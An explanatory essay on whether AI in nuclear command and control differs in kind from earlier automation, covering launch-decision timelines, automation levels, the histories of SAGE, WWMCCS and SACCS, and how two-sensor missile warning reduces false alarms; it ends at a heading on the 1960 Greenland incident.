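# Whether artificial intelligence in nuclear forces differs in kind from earlier automation

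## What jobs does a nuclear force do, and what does it mean to automate one?

Automation in nuclear forces is the use of machines, mostly computers, for work on nuclear weapons that people did or could do: designing them, watching for an attack, writing war plans, and passing on a launch order. It is nearly as old as the weapons. American designers used computers in the 1940s, and in the late 1950s an air-defence system called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) linked early warning to the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the network that linked them as one of the first computer networks. Armed forces now want to use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the same work, and analysts disagree about whether this continues the earlier automation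 or differs in kind from it.

A state's nuclear enterprise consists of the armed services, command bodies, laboratories and plants that design, maintain, plan for and operate its nuclear weapons. Its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system comprises the sensors, computers, links, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack and give or withhold a nuclear order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 cites an estimate that the American version includes 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* lists five functions for them: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing the forces and managing the forces.

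NC3 has to meet two competing demands. Crews must always be able to carry out a launch the President orders, and no weapon may ever detonate without that order. Machines help meet both demands. Very-low-frequency transmitters can get the order to submerged submarines, and electronic locks that open only with a code help prevent unauthorized detonation.

Most of what follows concerns the United States, because its chain of command is the best documented. Other countries' systems differ a good deal. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), China runs a simpler system without Cold War hardware to retrofit, while India and Pakistan put nuclear decisions under collective bodies and keep their command hubs close to the political centre.

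### One warning, from detection to flight

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later criticized American launch procedures, estimated minute by minute what would follow a Russian missile launch. The table condenses his estimate from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019).

| Job | Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | An infrared satellite picks up the missile's hot plume and sends the data to the warning centres |
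| First assessment | 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
| Consultation | 4–10 | Officers notify the President and dial in advisers; the head of Strategic Command sets out the threat and the options |
| Further assessment | 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted impact areas |
| Decision | 10–17 | The President deliberates |
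| Authentication | 17–17.5 | The President names an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| Transmission | 18–20 | The Pentagon war room formats and sends the order |
| Launch | 20–27 | Crews check the order, target and unlock the missiles, and fire them from their silos |
| Flight | to 50–60 | American warheads reach Russian targets |

The first Russian warheads explode on American soil at 27 to 30 minutes, so the silo-based missiles launch with almost no time to spare. Missiles from submarines close to the coast could arrive in 15 minutes, which would shorten the time available in every row of the table.

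The Department of Defense divides the warning process into surveillance by sensors, correlation of the sensor data with intelligence, warning, and assessment. In the warning step, staff watch automated displays and confirm what they show by voice conference with the sensor sites. The assessment is based on the sensor data and on whether the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, judges those data to be valid.

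One of the checks is a rule called dual phenomenology, under which two independent sensors that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, should report the same event. Accounts differ on whether an alert must wait for both. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system raises an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Blair's timeline, however, the President may already be on the line at minute 4, about six minutes before the ground radars can report anything. Perhaps the first call is made on satellite data alone and the full assessment waits for the radars. The Department of Defense says only that two sources help to clarify the situation and make the assessment as credible as possible, which is weaker than forbidding any alert until both have detected the threat.

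The President's consultation before a launch can be brief and include few advisers. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reports exercises and real incidents in which none of the senior advisers joined the call in time, leaving the President alone with the head of Strategic Command, whose briefing may be as short as thirty seconds. Nobody on the call has a veto. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that even the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the President's chief military adviser, is in the chain of communication but not the chain of command for a launch.

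Once the President has chosen, the work becomes clerical and very fast. The order is shorter than a social-media post. It contains the war plan, the time of the strike, an unlock code and an authentication code that the crews compare with codes in their own safe. Blair points out that the war room and the alternate command centres hold all the codes in the order, so the crews can confirm that it came from one of those places but must trust that the President gave it. A termination order sent after that would almost certainly come too late to stop the launch.

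Estimates of how long the President has to decide differ. Blair's timeline gives about seven minutes, and his earlier article gives six or less in some cases; NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risk, gives at most twelve. The time needed to carry out the decision is more certain. According to a 1975 RAND report published by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the President's decision.

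In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) object to the picture of a conveyor belt. In their account, leaders move back and forth between assessing the situation and working out options, a nuclear strike is one possible outcome but not the default, and the time available may run to hours or days. This is a fair correction to the table, which describes one extreme case. But they accept that in that case, a massive attack on the silos, the President would have a limited number of minutes to order a launch before the missiles were lost.

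### The work of peacetime

The options that the President hears at minute 9 come out of long preparation. War planning starts with guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense. Commands then nominate targets, engineers model how each structure would respond to a nuclear explosion, and planners match weapons to aim points. The central arithmetic is simple. Let WSR stand for the reliability of the weapon system, PLS for the chance that it survives an enemy strike before launch, and PTP for the chance that it gets through the defences. The probability of arrival (PA) is their product:

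PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

Multiplying this by the probability of damage (PD), the chance that a weapon which arrives does the required damage, gives the damage expectancy (DE):

DE = PA × PD

Suppose, for illustration, that all four inputs are 0.9. The damage expectancy is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A planner who finds that too low can assign a second weapon. If the two weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one does the damage rises to 1 − (1 − 0.66)², or about 0.88. Each step is easy, but a plan repeats such steps for a long list of targets, each with its own flight times and weapons, so planners wanted machines to do the work.

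Weapon design is even further removed from the President's decision to use nuclear weapons. Designers have to predict how a device will behave as it explodes, and they do much of this by calculation. In the United States, warhead work is the responsibility of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic forces describes as a semi-autonomous agency of the Department of Energy. A mistake in a design code may go unnoticed for years, but colleagues also have years to find it, whereas a mistake on a warning display has to be caught within minutes.

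### Automation, autonomy and augmentation

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person did or could do. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) uses a narrower definition, limited to functions that a person formerly carried out. The words "could do" matter for nuclear forces because they cover satellites that detect rocket plumes. No person ever did that job from orbit, but a person could in principle watch the raw infrared feed.

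Autonomy is a machine's freedom to choose its actions without a person's approval, within limits set beforehand. A fully automatic machine can have no autonomy. For example, Saltini and colleagues mention software that composes an authenticated launch message very quickly, but only after a person has made the decision.

Augmentation means using a machine to inform or advise a person who still makes the decision. It overlaps with automation. For example, a computer that works out impact points automates the calculation and also augments the officer who reads the result.

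People often propose keeping a "human in the loop" as the safeguard against autonomy. Strictly, the phrase means that a machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. Cortino and Murphy use it more broadly, to mean that humans are the authoritative and morally responsible decision-makers on lethal force. They also cite an American objection, from a 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, that the phrase obscures the issue because many weapon platforms already in common use involve very little human interaction.

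Whether a nuclear force "is automated" is therefore too coarse a question. The best-known early scale of automation had ten levels, from all human to all machine, which implied that any increase in automation reduced human control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out that decision. Each can range separately from fully manual to fully automatic.

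A simple radar alarm shows how the scheme works. The radar sends out pulses and records the echoes, and a computer fits a path to them and extends it to a point of impact. If that point lies in North America, a bell rings. Acquisition is almost fully automatic, and so is analysis, because the computer predicts the impact point and checks it against a rule. Selecting a decision is manual, since an officer hears the bell and chooses what to do. Carrying out the choice is also manual if it consists of picking up a telephone. Connecting the alarm to a missile launcher instead might take only a length of cable. The last two functions would then go from manual to fully automatic, while the first two would stay the same.

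Automation is just as uneven across the American chain. Satellites and radars gather the data with little human help, while people and software share the analysis. The President alone decides whether to launch, and no machine can make that decision. Software then helps compose the order, crews check and execute it by hand, and after launch the missile flies with nobody aboard.

Parasuraman and colleagues caution that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An officer who once read echoes and now reads a display has a different job, part of which is to judge the display. The usual worry about that job is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

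### Rules, learned models and language models

A rule-based system is a program that responds according to rules its developers wrote. If the radar alarm's rule is "ring when signal x exceeds threshold t", an engineer chose t, presumably for a reason, and a colleague can read the rule and dispute it. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, calls such systems predictable and transparent. However, developers must keep rewriting the rules to fit situations they did not foresee.

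A learned model is a program whose responses depend on numerical parameters fitted to data. Suppose the same alarm takes several measurements, x₁, x₂ and so on, for brightness, speed and direction. It might ring when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … exceeds t. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights w by repeatedly adjusting them until the program's outputs match the known answers in many recorded examples as closely as possible. The program then applies the weights to new signals. With three weights, an engineer could still see which measurements matter. Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, passes the data through many layers of such sums, with far too many weights for anyone to examine one by one.

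A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions, summarise documents and propose actions. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to improve the predictions. Today's models are based on the transformer, a design that Google introduced in 2017. Developers can then fine-tune a general model for a specialised field with much less data. An LLM can produce a much wider range of outputs than the alarm, which can only ring a bell. It could draft the intelligence summary, list the options and answer the commander's questions about both, in fluent prose whether or not the content is right.

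Writers disagree about which of these programs count as AI. SIPRI uses a broad definition, under which an AI system is any machine that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. By that definition, missile-warning software is rule-based AI, and AI has been part of NC3 since the Cold War. Saltini and colleagues mostly call the same kind of software "automated" and treat AI as something that modernisation may now add. Neither usage is wrong, but the choice between them can by itself determine whether AI in nuclear forces counts as old or new. The terms "rule-based" and "learned" are more useful here because they describe how a program came to behave as it does.

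### Three meanings of "different in kind"

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) brought together fourteen experts, some of whom held that recent AI worsens familiar nuclear risks rather than creating new ones. The volume's summary also warns that learning systems are opaque, hard to predict and liable to fail in conditions slightly different from their training. These views are compatible because a machine may be new in one respect and ordinary in another, and at least three respects matter here.

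One test of whether AI differs in kind from earlier automation is whether it takes over a function that no earlier machine has performed. How the machine works inside doesn't matter for this test. A crude rule-based device that launched missiles on its own authority would differ in kind, which is why the comparison should include Perimeter, the Soviet system for sending launch orders if the leadership has been destroyed. A learned model that only replaced the threshold in a radar alarm would not.

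Another test is whether a machine's behaviour is set by rules that somebody wrote or by fitting to data. By this test, that alarm may differ in kind from earlier automation, because nobody wrote down the condition that triggers it, even though it still alerts the same officer in the same room. How deep this difference goes is disputed, since a very large program of written rules can also be too complex for people to understand.

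The remaining test is whether existing checks would still catch the machine's errors. Each check catches a particular kind of fault. A second sensor exposes the failure of the first, a voice call to the radar site can expose a false alarm that arose between the site and the display, and codes expose a forged order. Suppose an LLM writes the summary an officer uses to brief the President, and the summary misstates the size of the attack. Both sensors work, staff at the radar site confirm its data, and every code matches, so only a person who compares the summary with the data would notice the error. A tired staff officer could make the same mistake, so the test is whether the people and procedures that would catch the officer's error would also catch the model's, within the minutes listed in the table.

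## How did the United States military acquire, test and replace its nuclear command computers?

How soon nuclear forces could use AI for any job depends partly on the institutions that would have to buy, test and eventually replace it. Three American systems are documented well enough to judge how such institutions perform: SAGE, the air-defence network of the 1950s; the standard computers of the World Wide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) in the 1970s; and the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, a message system that ran on floppy disks until 2019.

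### SAGE and the change of threat

After the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, the US government turned to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for an air-defence system that would cover North America. IBM, whose machines ran the system, calls it the largest computer project of its time. In an Air Force film transcribed by the Computer History Museum (2017), the narrator warns that in a mass raid, fast bombers could be overhead before defenders had determined their tracks. Defenders need an aircraft's track, the line through its successive radar positions, to predict where it will be when a fighter arrives.

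SAGE took over that plotting. Radar sites across the United States and Canada sent data to direction centres, which could order interceptor squadrons to attack, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Air Defense*. Computers at the centres sorted the data and displayed them as tracks on a screen. Each operator's console showed the activity in one assigned piece of airspace. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, the operator could ask for information about an object and use a light gun, a hand-held pointing device, to assign an identification number to an aircraft on the screen.

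The computer then sent its instructions to the fighter. In one account of an intercept, republished by Pocket, data from the ground steered the aircraft through its autopilot while the pilot worked only the throttle. Once the bomber came within range of the fighter's own radar, the pilot took control, chose a weapon and fired. The autopilot then flew the fighter home. In the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, SAGE automated the gathering and analysis of information almost completely, but people still identified targets and fired at them.

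The first parts of the SAGE air defense system entered service in 1958. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *The SAGE Air Defense System* says the project began in 1951, reached full deployment in 1963, and cost more than the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, puts the cost at about three times that of the Manhattan Project.

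By 1963 the main threat came from ballistic missiles, against which interceptor aircraft were useless. Sankaran reports that the Air Force concluded Soviet missiles could destroy SAGE itself long before the first bombers crossed the Arctic Circle. In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Congress that without a defence against missiles, a defence against bombers would contribute very little, and the centres eventually closed. SAGE had some value in the meantime, since the Federation of American Scientists counts the ability to meet a bomber attack among the American advantages in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The system did roughly what its designers had intended, but it took twelve years, and by then the main threat had changed.

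### One family of computers for very different users

WWMCCS grew out of the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961, during which President Kennedy and his advisers lost track of events on the ground. The administration then wanted a command system that answered to civilian leaders. A task force under Earle Partridge, a retired Air Force general, designed one by November, and McNamara ordered the military to put it into operation in June 1962. The first computer reserved for the national leadership arrived in the Pentagon that autumn. Pearson (2000) notes in *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* that the command centre did not yet handle enough data to justify it. He adds that a harder problem was that nobody knew what information the system's users would need in a crisis, although McNamara had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to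 specify it.

Without an answer, each headquarters bought the computers that suited it. By the late 1960s WWMCCS had 158 computer systems at 81 locations. They included 16 makes of computer and used 32 programming languages, and many could not exchange data. According to Pearson, during fighting in Vietnam in 1969 an urgent message took an hour to pass between two offices in the same Pacific headquarters complex because their equipment was incompatible.

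Buying one family of machines could solve this problem and others. Sites could share programs instead of each writing its own. The Pentagon could train everyone on the same equipment and get a volume discount. After a nuclear attack, survivors could take parts from damaged centres to repair working ones. Standard machines might also one day form a network, as the military's experimental ARPANET was beginning to show. Another reason to replace the old computers was that good civilian programmers did not want to work on them, because it held back their careers.

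The planners knew that users' needs differed, and their specifications covered four kinds of work: control of combat forces, scientific calculation, and two sorts of support for headquarters staff. They hoped to meet all four with a small selection of commercial hardware and software. McNamara opened the study in January 1966, and the plan at first called for about a hundred computers. In November 1969 the Pentagon announced a minimum of 34, with an option on 35 more. The House Appropriations Committee then told it to reconsider, and by June 1970 the minimum had dropped to 15, with an option on 20. Pearson writes that, by some accounts, this caution delayed the purchase by more than a year. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted 35 systems at 27 sites in a letter to the manufacturer, Honeywell, whose contract was signed on 15 October 1971.

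The Pentagon paid $55.9 million for the Honeywell computers, well below its own estimate. Their design was better suited to batch processing, where a computer works through a queue of jobs such as payroll, than to interactive processing, where it answers users as they type. According to GAO's *The World Wide Military Command And Control System* (1980), the machines had to load each program whole, in blocks of 25,000 to 40,000 characters. Other computers already on the market, including some of Honeywell's, loaded only the part in use, in "pages" of 3,000 or 4,000 characters. A memory of 120,000 characters, for example, would hold three or four whole programs, or at least thirty pages. With whole programs in memory, the machines would slow down most when many officers used them at once, as would happen in a crisis.

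The Pentagon replied that its machines ran interactively every day and that NASA used a Honeywell system to monitor space shuttle launches. GAO charged that the Pentagon's machines ran interactively but inefficiently. It cited letters the commander of NORAD wrote more than a year before the purchase as evidence that the need for interactive machines was already known.

### The 1977 exercise

In the mid-1970s the military linked six of the sites in an experimental network. An internal memorandum of March 1976 recorded a failure about every 35 minutes. The Joint Chiefs tested the network from 1 to 16 March 1977 in an exercise called Prime Target. At four of the six sites, an average of 62 per cent of attempts to use it ended in an "abnormal termination", meaning that a hardware or software failure cut the work short.

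The Pentagon complained that GAO's table left out successful log-ons, which users at those four sites had achieved in 707 of 772 attempts. GAO added them to the table and recalculated the failure rate. It divided the same number of failures, about 475, by the 707 sessions that had started, and the rate rose to 67 per cent.

A better objection was that one session could last for hours and process hundreds of transactions before it failed, so the failure rate does not tell how much work the users lost. The Pentagon also had newer figures. During the Guyana crisis of November 1978, the network was available 95.5 per cent of the time. GAO answered that availability is the time for which components can be used, whereas reliability is whether a user can finish a task with them. If a task needs n components and each works with probability r, the chance R that all of them work is

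R = rⁿ

With seven components at a site and r = 0.99, R is about 0.93. With 42 components across all six sites, it falls to 0.66. GAO offered these numbers only as an illustration, and the second is pessimistic, because an officer exchanging data with one other site might depend on only 14 components, which gives 0.87. Even that would mean a failure more than one time in eight, though each component worked 99 per cent of the time.

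The Guyana crisis also exposed a problem that availability figures would not show. A power cut disconnected the Joint Chiefs' crisis team from a computer teleconference. When the power returned, the computer still listed the team as signed on and blocked it from signing on again. The team was out of contact for over an hour.

Yet people liked the network. Its fast data exchange let air transport planners complete their preliminary movement tables during an exercise for the first time. In July 1977, four months after Prime Target, the Joint Chiefs approved the network for operational use. Officials told GAO that only further use would solve its problems. That December, the agency responsible for military communications reported untested software patches that crashed the system, poorly trained technicians, missing spare parts and unreliable electricity.

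GAO's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (1979) evaluated the whole computer programme and found little if any improvement after about $1 billion of spending, with no single organisation in charge of money and management. The Pentagon called the findings inaccurate and misleading. Its own 1979 survey, based on 272 interviews with users, largely supported GAO on performance, since users did not think the system adequate in a fast-moving crisis. The survey differed on the main cause, attributing the problems more to late, inaccurate and incomplete reports from the forces than to the hardware. In a large mobilisation exercise in 1978, for example, the computers could answer many questions almost at once, but their data were on average 8 to 12 hours old. Faster computers alone would not have fixed this delay, because the reports arrived by ordinary military message.

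Packard, the deputy defense secretary who ordered the computers, had expected them to last about six years. In January 1981, more than nine years after the contract, the Department of Defense gave Congress a plan to modernise them, *Modernization of the WWMCCS Information System (WIS)* (1981). GAO was still assessing that plan in October, in *The World Wide Military Command and Control Information System* (1981).

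### The floppy disks

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) has the narrower job of carrying emergency messages, including any order to launch, from command centres to nuclear forces. It shares its initials with a 1960s Strategic Air Command system whose software took years to debug. PC Gamer's *The US Air Force has finally stopped using floppy disks* dates the current system to the 1970s and identifies its computer as an IBM Series/1. Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye* reports that the disks were in service for more than fifty years, which would mean they were introduced before 1969 and is probably too long.

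The disks were eight inches across and, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The U.S. Nuclear Program Still Uses Eight-Inch Floppy Disks*, held 80 kilobytes, less than many digital photographs take up today. A television report made them famous in 2014, and federal auditors drew attention to them again in 2016, when the Pentagon promised to replace the system. The Air Force switched to solid-state digital storage in June 2019, according to Insinna's *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*, but it did not replace the Series/1 computer. *Update complete US nuclear weapons no longer need floppy disks* (2019) reports that an Air Force spokesman confirmed in October that SACCS was still in use.

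The disks lasted because the computer that used them still worked, and the officers in charge saw an advantage in its age. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," said Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, who commanded the squadron responsible (The Washington Times, 2019). An IP address is the number that other machines on a network use to find a computer. An attacker on another continent has no way into a computer that isn't connected to the internet.

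The defence is a sound argument for isolating the computer, but an isolated computer can also be new. The Air Force replaced the storage without, as far as anyone has reported, connecting the machine to anything. Isolation also does little against a dishonest technician or a tampered spare part. Age creates problems too. The WWMCCS network lost time to missing parts and to technicians who could not repair it, even when much of its equipment was only a few years old.

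### Modernisation now

The current programme has to renew the whole NC3 system. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, writes that many of its components were built on analogue technology and are only now becoming digital. He expects this to make the system faster and more resilient, but also vulnerable to cyber attack in ways the old equipment was not, which is partly Rossi's point. A single price for the work would mean little without a statement of what it covers. The Pentagon made this complaint about WWMCCS, where $1 billion covered the computing while estimates for the whole command system ran to $10–15 billion.

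Formally, responsibility is clearer than it was in the 1970s. The Air Force has designated NC3 a weapon system, and the commander of US Strategic Command leads the enterprise with support from a dedicated centre. But Hays finds too many responsibilities divided among other organisations. NC3 must also fit a wider project to connect American forces on land, at sea, in the air and in space. That project's priorities may differ from a nuclear commander's.

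### Why replacement is slow

| System | Work began | Entered service | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 1951 | 1958; complete in 1963 | Missiles had become the main threat by 1963; the centres later closed |
| WWMCCS standard computers | 1966 | From the 1971 contract | Expected to last about six years; replacement still in planning in 1981 |
| SACCS | By the 1970s | 1970s | New storage in 2019; the computer stayed |

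The table shows that the first working system took five to seven years where the starting date is clear. That is slow but not unusual for a large engineering project. The institutional problem is clearer in how long the military took to retire its computers, because nobody had a deadline for replacing a machine that still worked.

Safety is the most respectable explanation for keeping old computers. Hays describes nuclear surety, the official effort to keep weapons safe, secure and under control, as leaving no margin for error, and a programme with that standard has good reason to leave a working machine alone. But certification explains only part of the WWMCCS case, because managers released software patches without the standard tests, which led to repeated failures. Certification did block progress in one important place. Strategic Air Command refused to connect its main computer, which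 held the nuclear war plan, to the network without "multilevel security". This would let one machine hold data at several levels of secrecy and show each user only the permitted part, but nobody had yet certified a network that could do so.

Budget cuts shrank the computer order in 1969 and 1970, and funding rules also distorted choices. A Pentagon official told a journalist at the time that leasing a computer drew on operating funds, while buying one meant asking for "a big new chunk of money". This favoured keeping computers that were already installed. But a lack of money cannot explain WWMCCS's problems as a whole, since the programme spent about $1 billion and GAO still found little to show for it.

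Divided ownership is the better supported explanation, because the same complaint recurs across half a century. In 1970 Packard could not find out how much the Pentagon spent on communications. In 1978 a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, proposed a central agency for command systems. The armed services all opposed it, and the board's chairman dropped the idea. In 2026 Hays still described responsibility as fragmented. SAGE, which had a clearer mission and a single main customer, went from idea to first service in seven years, even though its engineers had to invent much of the technology. But central control is not enough by itself. The standard computers were a centralising project, and they gave every headquarters the same batch-processing machine.

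Secrecy made outside criticism harder. GAO reported complete access to only 66 per cent of the information it considered relevant. The Joint Chiefs replied that they had denied 21 of 112 requested documents, and that about half of those denials were no longer in dispute. Yet the Pentagon had recognised the same problems itself in 1966, so it was not held back by ignorance. Secrecy probably did more damage by keeping the war-plan computer off the network.

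Albert Babbitt, the WWMCCS system engineer, also gave reasons for going slowly. He held that nobody could specify a command system completely at the start, because technology and circumstances would change before it was finished. He thought it better to install a modest system and let it grow with its users. The Pentagon added that replacing hardware and software at the same time would be a disaster. GAO, however, thought that nearly thirty years of computers in command posts was long enough to find out what commanders needed. Babbitt was surely right that specifying a system in advance is difficult, and SAGE is good evidence for this. But a system that grows gradually needs someone to remove the parts that do not work, and no one in WWMCCS had the authority to do that.

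### How quickly AI could follow

On this record, a new AI component deep inside the warning or launch chain would probably take five years or more to go from the decision to acquire it to routine service, and would then stay in use for decades. Three cases are a small sample, and they are well documented partly because they ran into trouble. But some of the old obstacles remain. In 2025 the head of Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate that using AI fully would require advanced computing platforms across several levels of classification. Strategic Air Command had raised a version of that problem in the 1970s.

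WWMCCS also shows that computers can enter nuclear command much faster. The Pentagon had its first command computer within months of McNamara's order, before it had enough data to need one. The experimental network became operational because its users found it useful, even though the Joint Chiefs knew about its failures. In the same way, a headquarters staff could try a language model that summarises reports and come to rely on it before anybody has decided that it belongs to nuclear command. The model would need no new silo equipment, and perhaps no separate purchase.

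Commercial AI, unlike the older computers, may keep changing after it is installed. A computer bought in 1971 was much the same machine in 1977, and its users had time to learn its faults. AI companies may issue a new version of a model every few months, and the new version may answer the same question differently. A command could keep one version and test it thoroughly. The Pentagon did something like this when it adapted Honeywell's operating system for military use, and by 1979 its version was more than five years behind the company's current software. The command could instead accept each update, but it would then have to repeat the tests every few months or skip them, as the managers of the WWMCCS network sometimes did.

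## How does a computer warn of a missile attack, and what happened when it was wrong?

The military used its standard WWMCCS computers for missile warning, among other jobs, but they were poorly suited to it. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), they had too little capacity, so NORAD had to put off 49 of its missile warning requirements. The system built around them gave false warnings of a Soviet attack in November 1979 and June 1980. Warning systems with quite different computers gave false alarms in Greenland in 1960 and in the Soviet Union in 1983.

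### From a signal to a predicted impact

After its engines burn out, a ballistic missile coasts along a path that depends almost entirely on gravity. A computer can therefore calculate where it will land from its position and velocity at one moment. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of radar stations in Greenland, Alaska and England, did this from the early 1960s. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes scanning radars with reflectors 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each projected two flat fans of radio energy, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A rising missile crossed the lower fan and then the upper one. The radar measured its direction, distance and speed, and the computer predicted the point of impact to within 300 miles.

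The two fans also helped filter out objects other than missiles. At 1,000 nautical miles from the radar, the fans were about 60 nautical miles apart, so a missile climbing at one nautical mile a second would take about a minute to pass between them. An echo that appeared in only one fan, or took far too long to reach the other, was unlikely to come from a missile. The designers also wanted tracking radars, which could follow a suspicious object continuously and so reduce false alarms.

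The results appeared on displays at NORAD. They showed where the missiles had come from, where they would land, how many minutes remained until the next impact, whether anyone was jamming the radars, and an overall alarm level. NORAD's computers sent nearly all of this to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

From 1971, American infrared satellites could detect a launch while the missile's engines were still burning. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues estimate in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* that this extended the warning of an attack over the North Pole from 15 minutes to perhaps 27. The system compares each infrared signal with signals from earlier Soviet launches. Hart and Goldwater, who investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee, note in *Recent False Alerts from the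 Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signals. A strict filter might miss a missile, while a loose one would swamp officers with irrelevant reports. The military kept the system sensitive and left people to distinguish launches from other events.

By 1980 four command posts judged the data: NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars reported to all four directly. All other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed the data and sent its conclusions to the other three. So an officer at SAC saw some of the evidence twice, once from the sensor and once from NORAD, and some of it only after NORAD's computers had processed it.

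### The conferences

When the data looked threatening or unusual, duty officers at the four posts conferred by telephone. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, more senior people joined the call. The table gives Hart and Goldwater's count of these calls.

| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
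| Threat assessment | Also senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the President | 0 | 0 |

There were about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in early 1980. Each followed either a real signal from the sensors or a change to the sensors that might produce strange signals. Officers therefore had constant practice in dismissing alarms, which probably protected them against automation bias but could also have taught them to dismiss a real attack.

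The four threat assessment conferences had very different causes. The one on 3 October 1979 began when a radar in Oregon picked up a spent rocket that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system reported it as a missile launched from a submarine. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, the military assistant to the President's national security adviser, who wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes" before the reported missile would strike.

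No instrument failed on 15 March 1980, when Soviet forces launched four real missiles for training from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Early in a missile's flight, the computer can give only a range of possible paths, called a threat fan. One missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported the same day in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

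The other two conferences, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, arose from faults at NORAD itself. GAO adds a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980. But NORAD's own chronology, which Budura prepared the following month in *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), records only a missile display conference that day, so the senators' count is probably right.

### Why two kinds of sensor should agree

Dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, works because different things cause false alarms in infrared sensors and radars. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. The moon returns a strong radar echo but does not look like a plume. A second radar of the same design would help if the first broke down, but the moon could cause false alarms in both.

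An example with invented numbers shows how much the second sensor is worth. Let p be the chance of an attack on a given day and f the chance of a false alarm. If the sensor never misses a real attack, and p is small, the chance that an alarm means an attack is

P(attack, given an alarm) ≈ p / (p + f)

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and a sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 100. In a million days it would report one real attack and about 10,000 false ones, so the chance that a given alarm is real is about 1 in 10,000. If a second sensor has the same error rate but fails independently, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 days. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to about 1 in 100.

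A shared fault can remove most or all of this gain. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a computer that handles both sensors' reports. On one day in 1,000, that computer makes both sensors appear to report an attack. The sensors can also give unrelated false alarms on the same day, so the joint false-alarm rate is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, and the chance that an alarm is real falls to about 1 in 1,100. If every false alarm comes from the shared computer, the second sensor does nothing to reduce false alarms.

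| Sensors | Ordinary day (p = 1 in 1,000,000) | Crisis (p = 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Two, independent | 1 in 100 | 10 in 11 |
| Two, a tenth of false alarms shared | 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 2 |
| Two, all false alarms shared | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11 |

The right-hand column shows the same sensors in a crisis so severe that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000. Two independent alarms that would almost certainly be false on a quiet day would then probably be true. The example leaves out what the supposed attack looks like, which officers can also use to judge an alarm. In 1980 and 1983, officers doubted the alarms partly because the attack on the screen made no sense.

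### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

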